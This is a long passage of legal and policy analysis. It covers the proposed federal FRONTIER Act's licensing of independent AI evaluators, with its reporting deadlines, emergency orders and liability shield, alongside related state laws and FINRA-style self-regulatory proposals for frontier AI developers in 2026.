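The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, would have to publish a report on each new model it releases. It would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Whether the company needs an outside review depends on its finances over the previous three years:

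| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

A company must meet both financial conditions to reach a tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but objects that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. With no revenue, it would need no outside review. He also objects that the department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with fewer operations, those models could fall outside the law.

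The annual audit in section 4 is separate from the IVO's assessment and less demanding. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed that framework. The auditor needs relevant experience but no license. It cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

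A company could pass this audit by promising little in its framework and doing what it promised, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. King compares the audit to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and the IVO's assessment to judging whether the argument is sound. The June draft gave both jobs to the IVO. Separating them makes sense while experts are scarce, because an ordinary auditing firm with some technical help could probably do the compliance check.

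### A license for the evaluator's own plan

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue licensing rules within 180 days of the law's enactment, after public notice and comment. Organizations applying for a license would then each submit a plan describing the tests and measures they intended to use, how they would recommend corrections and check them, how they would keep their methods up to date, and who would do the work.

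The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The plan would have to "ensure" that the models the IVO assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No set of tests can guarantee that, so the Under Secretary would presumably have to accept plans that make it likely.

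The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

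Suppose one IVO estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, an average of 10 deaths a year. If the model's medical uses would save 50 lives a year, the benefits seem to outweigh the risk. A second IVO puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, which raises the average to 100 deaths a year and reverses the conclusion. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably. Even if the two IVOs agreed on the numbers, they might disagree about whether saving 50 lives a year with fair certainty can justify a small chance of an epidemic. That judgment is mostly about how much danger the public should accept, and the bill would have a private body make it first.

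King considers this flexibility the bill's greatest strength. Congress would not have to write technical standards that would soon be out of date, and IVOs would compete to offer better methods. King expects developers to avoid IVOs with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. The bill's approach resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which governments set goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

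Each developer would choose its own IVO, so developers might also avoid those known for being strict. The bill leaves most of the safeguards against this to the Commerce Department's rules on conflicts of interest. It bans result-based fees for compliance auditors but not for IVOs, and it does not stop a developer from switching IVOs after a bad report. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent. The licensing rules would need to cover both fees and switching from the start, because developers' first choices of IVO could shape the market before the first annual report had any effect.

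### The right to see everything relevant

A developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted documents, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer could impose narrow rules to protect trade secrets, and the IVO's report would have to describe any serious limit on its access. The assessment would also cover models the developer used only internally. These terms would be much stronger than the individually negotiated contracts under which most evaluators have worked.

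Access is also where the private body would come closest to coercive power. The IVO would decide what to request, and a company that wrongly refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO could not collect that penalty itself; the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted into the system, would have to sue.

The Fifth Circuit objected to the horse-racing Authority because the Authority chose whom to investigate, search and sue. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress chooses whom to investigate by covering every very large developer, and public lawyers choose whom to sue, so the access rules seem likely to survive that objection. A judge who considers all investigation under federal law to be executive work might still object to the IVO's demands for records.

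### An adverse report, day by day

An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and more often if it judged the risks serious enough. Suppose a very large developer receives a report on March 1. The IVO has found that users can get around the model's pathogen filter and recommends switching off detailed biology answers until the company builds a second filter. The Commerce Department receives the report at the same time.

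By March 15 the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation. The developer replies that it will monitor suspicious users more closely but leave the biology answers on. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this response is adequate, and on March 22 it concludes that the response is inadequate. By March 31 the developer must send the department a "post-assessment report" that includes this opinion. It must also publish a summary of the IVO's original findings and a redacted copy of the March 1 report.

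| Date | Step | What is compulsory | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO reports to the developer and the department | The IVO must report its findings | The developer need not yet change anything |
| March 15 | The developer replies | A truthful written reply | Probably, agreeing to the recommended fix |
| March 22 | The IVO gives its opinion on the reply | A signed opinion | The opinion does not restrict the model |
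| March 31 | The developer reports to the department and publishes the findings | Both disclosures | The department need not respond |

The model remains on sale throughout. The developer's most serious legal risk is missing a step, because each day of delay counts as a separate violation. Sending the post-assessment report ten days late could bring a penalty of up to $10 million.

The public would learn about the weak filter by the end of March, but might not learn that the IVO found the company's reply inadequate. The bill requires the developer to publish the original report, while the later opinion goes only to the developer and then to the department. Material the department receives is exempt from public-records requests. Requiring publication of the opinion too would make a refusal much harder to hide without giving the IVO more power.

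### Whether a developer may refuse a fix

On the better reading of the bill, refusing a recommended fix is not in itself a violation. The recommendations appear in section 5(f), which sets out what the IVO must include in its report but does not require the developer to follow them. Section 5(f) is also missing from the list of provisions that carry a penalty for developers. The June draft's list left out the corresponding provision too, so the omission is probably deliberate.

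A government lawyer could still argue that developers must follow the recommendations. Under the June draft, developers would have described the actions they had taken, "if any", to carry out the recommendations. The July bill drops those two words and requires a description of what the developer has done or intends to do "to implement the corrective actions". That change could suggest that Congress expected developers to act. The Commerce Department would also have to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This phrase appears in a list of rules for IVOs, so it most naturally refers to their conduct, but the department might try to use it to make developers follow recommendations.

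Such a rule would change the constitutional position, because an IVO's recommendation would bind a company even though no official had decided the fix was necessary. Congress could remove the doubt by restoring "if any" and stating that a recommendation is binding only if the department adopts it through a lawful order or rule.

Accepting a fix could have more legal effect than refusing one. Section 4 requires a developer to follow its published framework, so if the company in the example wrote a second filter into its framework and then failed to build it, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. It could revise the framework instead, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days if the change was significant. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to make the improvement informally and leave it out of the framework, which would give the annual auditor less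 to check.

A refusal would have other consequences. The developer could not mislead the department about what it had done, and if the IVO found that an earlier statement was no longer accurate, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. The bill also gives developers no immunity from lawsuits, so someone harmed because of the weak filter could try to use the IVO's warning to show that the company had known about the danger and left the biology answers on.

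### Whether a private test becomes a public rule

Approving an IVO's plan would bind the IVO to the tests in it, since the IVO could lose its license by departing from them. The tests would not bind developers in the same way, because the bill does not require a model to pass them before release. A model could fail every test in an approved plan and stay on sale. Two IVOs could also use different thresholds for the same danger, whereas a public safety rule would normally apply to all companies alike.

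This separation helps the bill meet the subordination test, but it depends on what Congress and the Commerce Department do later. If a future law banned the release of any model that failed its IVO's assessment, the IVOs' tests would work as public rules, even though the department had approved them in a licensing decision and the public had never commented on them.

Updates would then be a particular problem. Each plan must explain how the IVO will keep its tests current, but the bill does not require separate approval of each change. An IVO could lower its danger threshold under an approved method for revising tests, and Commerce might not learn of the new threshold until it read a report. As long as the result is advisory, the IVO needs this freedom to keep up with new models.

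The department can already make a good recommendation compulsory more directly, by adding it to its minimum rules for frameworks after notice and comment. In the pathogen example, notice and comment would let other developers and outside scientists challenge the evidence for a second filter before the department required one. The process would also take months, so it would suit a lasting weakness better than a sudden danger.

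### The urgent route

Under the July bill, if an IVO determines that a model's inadequate precautions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but can also decide to do nothing. The June draft had no section on emergency orders, and under it the IVO would have referred certain violations to the Attorney General within seven days.

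Suppose the IVO reaches this conclusion on April 1 and refers the case by April 4. The Secretary agrees and serves a provisional order on April 5, which takes effect immediately. Normally, the Secretary must first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary may skip it but must explain why in writing.

The developer has until April 15 to ask for a hearing. If it waits until that day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by May 15. The department must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it, although the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. The provisional order lapses on May 20, after 45 days. It lapses earlier if the Secretary rules quickly on the hearing request and does not issue a final order within a week.

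A final order requires a written finding with the facts and reasons, and it lasts for 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for another 90 days as often as necessary, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed. Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

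If the Secretary has not decided the hearing request by May 20, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue a final order or, unless the facts are materially different, another provisional one. Under the securities statute, by contrast, FINRA's proposed rule takes effect if the SEC does not act on time. The rule for emergency orders protects companies from indefinite suspension without a decision, but it could also return a dangerous model to the market because an understaffed department was late.

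A developer could bring a constitutional claim immediately but could not ask a court to review the evidence until the Secretary issued a final order. In the example, the developer would be off the market for 45 days before it could bring an ordinary legal challenge, which is a long time for a company that depends on one model. But a public official would have decided to exclude it, so the main objection in Alpine's case would not apply.

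The word "imminent" may also limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which arguably requires only that the risk exist now, even if the disaster is unlikely to happen soon. On that reading, the weak pathogen filter in the March example might justify an order immediately, while a narrower reading would require the Secretary to wait for signs that an attack was close. Congress should choose between these readings, because the IVO's duty to refer a case depends on the same phrase.

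These orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The provision could give developers a defense against a repeat of the export-control letter that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. It would not cover every such case, since the government could cite another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

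To use emergency orders well, the department must be able to judge the IVO's evidence. The bill usefully lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, but it has no section authorizing money for the new office's work. King notes that the June draft, which had CAISI licensing the IVOs, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. King argues that Congress should still fund CAISI to develop shared testing methods. Without that expertise, the Secretary might have to accept the IVO's findings without checking them, as the FAA often did with Boeing's.

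### Losing a license and avoiding a lawsuit

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license for a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, obsolete methods or a breach of its legal duties. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions. Under the June draft, an IVO might have lost its license on that last ground because a developer ignored its advice. The July bill adds an exception for cases where the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer's refusal to make the fix caused the failure.

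This exception is fair, but it gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness in case one later matters. A report with 200 recommendations could protect the IVO while making it hard for officials to find the three urgent ones. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their findings.

The bill also shields IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The definition of willful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and it requires an intentional wrong. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the department's rules and guidance could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

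Suppose an IVO carelessly copies last year's results into a new report and misses a model's dangerous ability, and 60 people die in an attack that used the model. Their families probably could not recover anything from the IVO. A company whose property the attack destroyed could not sue the IVO even if it had deliberately misreported the results.

The argument for immunity is that small evaluators could not insure against losses of this size and, without immunity, might refuse to assess the riskiest models, much as the credit rating agencies held back when Congress increased their liability in 2010. But immunity removes a financial reason to be careful.

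The protection is also uneven. It covers claims that arise from a catastrophe, which would usually follow a wrongful pass, but not a developer's claim that a careless adverse report lost it customers. An IVO's contract might exclude such a claim, and the developer might lose it anyway. Still, a cautious IVO would have more reason to fear a suit from a client it wrongly failed than one from the public over a wrongful pass. Congress could correct this by also protecting honest adverse findings, or by leaving IVOs liable for limited damages when they are grossly careless, whether they wrongly pass or wrongly fail a developer.

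### California's certificate as a shield

California first considered a certificate that would have protected the developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes the version of state senator Jerry McNerney's bill that came before it in April 2025. The state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for three years at a time. Certification would have been voluntary and open to any AI model or application, including those far less powerful than a frontier model.

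The certificate would have been an affirmative defense, a fact that defeats a lawsuit if the defendant proves it. Suppose a certified home-security system failed to respond to a break-in because its developer had been careless, and the burglar injured the owner. The owner would have lost a negligence case against the developer because the system had a valid certificate on the day of the injury, even if the certificate was withdrawn the next day. The defense covered personal injury and property damage, with an exception only for intentional misconduct.

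The developer could decline this reward, but for the injured owner it was closer to coercive power, since a private body's decision would have removed a legal right without the owner's consent and without hearing the owner's side. The attorney general could reject or revoke a certifier's designation but could not modify its plan, and no official would have reviewed the certificate before it blocked the lawsuit.

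The committee's analysis objected that immunity discourages care and makes injured people absorb losses they are not responsible for. It also criticized the controls on the certifiers. The bill set no threshold for independence from the AI industry, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. A certifier could design its plan for one part of the market and then certify products in another. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of bodies were qualified to be certifiers and that it was one of them. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill.

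Fathom has also welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would give it immunity if it became an IVO. Its stake in the bill does not make the idea wrong, and an organization that wants to do this work may well understand it better than most. But lawmakers should be wary of its advice on how much liability a certifier needs.

Later versions of SB 813 called the certifiers independent verification organizations, and one version would have had a new state commission, rather than the attorney general, designate them. This change could improve the choice of certifiers, but it would not by itself alter a certificate's effect on an injured person's case, which depended on the legal defense that certification provided.

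Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive, a trade publication, says the law establishes how verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and mentions no immunity for developers. Without a special defense, a favorable assessment is useful only as evidence, and a public court would decide how much it proved. The developer of the security system could show it to a jury as a sign of reasonable care, and the injured owner could reply that the assessor had never tested the alarm at night.

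Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, the law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the publication that the framework was a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI said it would rather the federal government require independent assessments but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

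As long as companies can choose whether to have an audit, a registry mainly helps them find auditors and compare their qualifications. The registry can become a license if a later law lets only registered auditors do certain work. Removing an auditor from the list would then take away part of its livelihood, so the auditor would need a fair hearing.

### Illinois, Virginia and Connecticut

Illinois, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to hire auditors under SB 315 but does not license those auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes in comparing the June draft with state laws. No state office has to examine an auditor in advance. This keeps the state from creating a small group of certifiers with control over the market, but it also makes it easier for a developer to choose a lenient auditor. California's registry might help an Illinois developer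 find a qualified auditor, and a registry entry could become a useful signal even without legal force in Illinois.

Earlier versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created an IVO licensing system similar to the one in the June draft. The version that passed directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the idea instead. The study changes nobody's legal position and gives Virginia time to see whether enough competent evaluators exist. Connecticut has chosen a pilot program, which could provide evidence about costs and delays that a study cannot. The pilot will be most useful if it records how often two evaluators disagree about the same system.

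Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the clause is aimed at, the last two of which require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

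The clause is less clear than that summary suggests, because King describes it as applying to "new" state laws, which might leave Illinois's existing mandate in place. But the ban on enforcing state laws would have little purpose if it covered only laws that states could no longer pass, so the sponsors' reading seems somewhat stronger. California's registry is more likely to survive if its duties fall on auditors, because the clause protects only developers.

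The ban on state laws has no delayed starting date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal compliance audits would begin a year later. The IVO assessments would begin up to a year after the department licensed the first IVO with room to take on a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that license. If nobody qualified, the largest developers would never need an IVO, and states could not require a substitute. Congress could avoid this gap by letting state audit laws stay in force until the federal reviews had started.

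The June draft would have blocked all state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but only for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that provision. The July version would block fewer state laws but has no expiry date, so states could not count on regaining the power they lost.

### Where the measures stood in December 2026

| Measure | Role of the private body | Status |
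|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Assesses the largest developers under a federal license | Not law; referred to two House committees in July |
| Great American AI Act | Would have checked compliance as well as safety | Discussion draft from June |
| California SB 813 | Assesses AI systems for compliance with state law | Signed September 9 |
| California AB 1405 | Enrolls in a state registry of auditors | Signed September 9 |
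| Illinois SB 315 | Audits large frontier developers | Enacted; audits start in January 2028 |
| Virginia SB 384 | None yet | Enacted as a study |
| Connecticut's pilot | Verifies AI on a trial basis | Pilot only |

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The Senate was working on its own AI bills, and news reports in September described several of them in similar terms.

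The safety bill reportedly blocked on September 29 was Senator Mark Warner's. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection stopped the bill and that Warner, a Virginia Democrat, promised to keep pushing. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a separate "kill switch" bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. In mid-September he asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance it, but the request failed, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*. A single senator can defeat such a request, so neither episode shows how a majority would vote.

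A third Senate proposal, a negotiators' draft described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, came closest to the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

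## Proposals for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act would license several evaluators to compete for developers' business, but only the Secretary of Commerce could issue orders. Other proposals in 2026 would have a single private body regulate all frontier developers, overseen by a federal agency. Google, the head of its AI laboratory, the Treasury secretary and a recent law graduate each wrote or helped to write a version between April and July. After White House efforts stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body that no agency would oversee.

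The proposals all cite FINRA but borrow different parts of it. Some would copy little more than its industry funding and expert staff, while others would copy its power to keep a company out of the market.

### Google and Hassabis

Google's June 2026 white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. A frontier model could at first be defined as one trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, until the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, replaced that definition with one based on what a model can do.

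At first, each developer would publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed the framework, and attest to the FARO that it had done so before releasing a substantially new model. Compulsory audits of the models themselves might follow once the FARO had adopted benchmarks. Google does not explain what would happen to a developer that failed an audit, or whether the FARO could stop a release. Google's president of global affairs described the audits as "voluntary" when he announced the plan (Walker, 2026).

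Before finishing the report, an auditor would let the developer plan its corrections, and would then send the report to the FARO in confidence. This might make companies more open with their auditors, but customers might never learn that a model they had used for months had failed a check. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish a redacted version of each assessment.

Google's list of precedents makes it harder to tell how strong a FARO would be. The list includes the accounting oversight board, whose members the SEC appoints and can dismiss, and the American Medical Association, which doctors don't have to join. A FARO modeled on the board could punish people, while one modeled on the association could mostly just advise them.

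Less than three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, asked for more in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that developers voluntarily share their models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

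Requiring models to pass a test creates a power to exclude them, but Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that a model had failed or whether its developer could appeal. The standards body would also choose the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier", and so determine which developers had to follow its rules. The essay mentions federal oversight but doesn't name an agency or explain what the agency could change.

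SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis had already discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories, and hoped to start the body by the end of the year. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

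### The Treasury plan and the companies' own body

In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries the report, adds that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and that President Trump had not yet seen it. Under the plan, AI companies would set safety standards with Wall Street firms, which were worried about cyberattacks. The report left the tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role unclear.

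The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, later described the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official instead of the SEC. The White House also drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, though it is unclear whether the order would have carried out Bessent's plan. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

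OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were already working on a body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

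SAFA would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for outside auditors. now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the standards as voluntary. The companies had not decided on SAFA's membership or whether it would test models itself or leave that to CAISI. The founders did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but SAFA would decide which models counted as frontier and could cover those developers later.

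Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The founders had not contacted everyone on the list, according to 李. METR's competitors could reasonably object if Barnes helped decide which auditors were qualified.

By December 2026 Congress had not enacted any version of the proposal that required legislation. The administration had chosen the September accord instead, under which each company picks its own auditor and no regulator approves the choice. Detailed reports from late September still described SAFA's launch date only as a hope.

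The remaining proposal comes from Mark Thomas, a graduate of Harvard Law School. In April, Thomas argued for an AI version of FINRA in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), which Google linked to in June. At the end of July, he revised the plan in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), which answered many of the questions the other proposals had left open. The table uses the July version.

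| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent's plan, as reported | Thomas | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Developers of frontier models | Nobody at first; later, any developer whose model reaches set scores must take the tests | Not reported | US developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Nobody; membership undecided |
| Who writes the tests? | The body, with federal experts | The body, at first in consultation with developers | AI and financial companies help set standards; no detail on tests | The body's technical staff | The body sets testing standards; who runs the tests is undecided |
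| Who approves them? | Silent, beyond federal oversight | Silent, beyond federal oversight | Unclear | The supervising agency | No public official |
| Who may block a release? | Silent | A pass becomes compulsory, but silent on who decides | Not reported | The body, through required tests; the agency for suspensions after release | Not reported |
| Who pays? | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear | Computing providers, through a levy | Not reported |
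| Who sits on the board? | Independent and industry directors, in no stated ratio | Independent experts and open-source representatives, among others | Not reported | A majority of independent governors, with elected industry governors | Undecided |

### How Thomas's regulator would work

Thomas would start with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but have the supervising agency update it and eventually replace it with a test of abilities. The agency could also designate a company that had plainly arranged its affairs to stay below the threshold. This is a clear improvement on Hassabis's version, because the threshold determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and members would gain from setting it to suit themselves.

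No existing agency fits the supervisor's role well. The SEC has long experience with private regulators but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a test for biological weapons. A new independent agency could take years to set up. Thomas would therefore build the supervisor out of CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department, but separate it from the standards institute that CAISI is now part of.

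The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Developers would elect the industry governors instead of each holding a seat, as in the April version. This change makes it harder for one company to push through a rule aimed at its rivals. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

A candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors to join the board. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would give the industry a veto over the people meant to restrain it. On a board with five industry seats and seven independent ones, any three industry governors could reject every candidate for an independent seat. If two of those seats stayed empty, the independent governors would lose their majority. The statute would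 need a way to prevent this, such as letting the agency fill any seat that stays vacant for 60 days.

The body's technical staff would draft rules with help from people on loan from developers. No rule would take effect without the agency's approval. Because an industry body might write one acceptable set of rules and then stop, the agency could also order it to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline. If the body failed to respond adequately, the agency could write the rule itself. This combines FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite one. Thomas would limit this combined power to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment, stated reasons and court review, so that a politically motivated agency could not take over the drafting.

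Suppose the agency learns that several models can help users make a dangerous pathogen, and on March 1 it gives the body 60 days to propose a test. If the body proposes a test so easy that every model passes, the agency can reject it and start writing a harder one on April 30. An industry that expects this has good reason to write a serious test the first time. The threat works only if the agency employs people who can tell an easy test from a hard one and can write a better test themselves.

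Members would have to pass the body's tests before deploying a model, even one for internal use only. Examiners, separate from the test designers, would also check how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to settle. The developer could then have a formal hearing, followed by appeals to the board, the agency and finally a federal court.

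The agency could bring its own cases, but would normally reserve its limited staff for large fines and for suspending models already on sale. A model that fails a required test cannot go on sale, however, and Thomas does not say whether the developer could release it during an appeal. If the settlement talks, the hearing and the board appeal took six weeks each, the body would keep the model off the market for 18 weeks before a public official had to review the case.

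A court might be more lenient about this than about FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine Securities, because a new model has no customers to lose. Still, it would be safer to send a disputed failure to the agency within days. Even the "lighter" sanctions Thomas leaves to the body could have a similar effect, since one of them is extra testing, and requiring three months of it before a release would block the release for that long.

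A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. In April, Thomas had proposed charging fees to developers instead. The levy would also raise money from the use of foreign and open models that run on American computers, and it would reduce any single developer's influence over the budget. Google would still be a large contributor, however, because it both provides computing power and develops frontier models.

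The body would propose its budget, the agency would approve it, and Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate. If providers earned $300 billion a year, a rate of 0.1% to 0.3% would give the body $300 million to $900 million. Thomas considers $1 million a year realistic for a good AI engineer, so 150 engineers would cost $150 million a year. The arrangement resembles the telephone charge that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, and should be legally safe as long as the agency, rather than the body, has the final say over the amount.

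Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not join the private body, because their staff could not get the necessary clearances and Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only if the body had certified it. This part of the plan most resembles the coal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1936, because American developers would hold seats on the body that decides whether a competitor can enter their market. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the agency itself could keep a register of approved versions, tested at public expense. Congress could use the same method for closed foreign models.

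Thomas accepts that a public agency could do all of this if Congress let it pay high salaries, collect a levy and skip some ordinary procedures. But he argues that Congress has never given one agency all those freedoms, while it has repeatedly given them to private regulators. The accounting oversight board weakens this argument a little, because it pays well above government rates and the courts treat it as part of the government.

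### Objections that apply even to a voluntary body

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a post quoted by The Straits Times, Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Zuckerberg reportedly also advised Trump against the companies' body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both run competing companies, which gives them a reason to object but also means such a body might harm them.

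Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train, so the cost of obeying safety rules would not keep anyone out. That is probably right, but rules can exclude competitors in ways other than cost. For example, no open-weight model could meet a SAFA standard that required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Thomas partly addresses this by having the public agency regulate open-weight models. SAFA would have no such agency, though antitrust law would still apply to it.

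Thomas also argues that an agency could watch a dozen AI developers more closely than FINRA can watch its thousands of brokerages, among which the fraudster Bernard Madoff could hide. But Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, and the SEC received detailed complaints about him for years before his fraud collapsed in 2008. Having fewer firms to watch would therefore help only if the agency were willing and able to investigate prominent ones.

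Industry funding creates a related problem, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares to banks paying for the ratings of their own securities before 2008. The article, whose three contributors include two former government AI officials, would let the industry pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. None of the five proposals includes this restriction. The restriction would probably improve the standards, but Congress or donors would have to provide the money every year.

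The same article warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that allies might not accept the verdicts of an American organization funded by American companies. Google hopes other countries will recognize FARO approvals in exchange for American recognition of theirs. Those countries have little reason to do so until they can see how the body reaches its decisions, which confidential audit reports would not show them.

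In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organizations could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

The history of credit ratings supports Steele, because no public body had a better assessment ready when the ratings on mortgage securities proved badly wrong. The Nasdaq affair supports him less directly, because the SEC had the power to act but did not use it. A private body needs a public authority alongside it, and that authority has to use its power.

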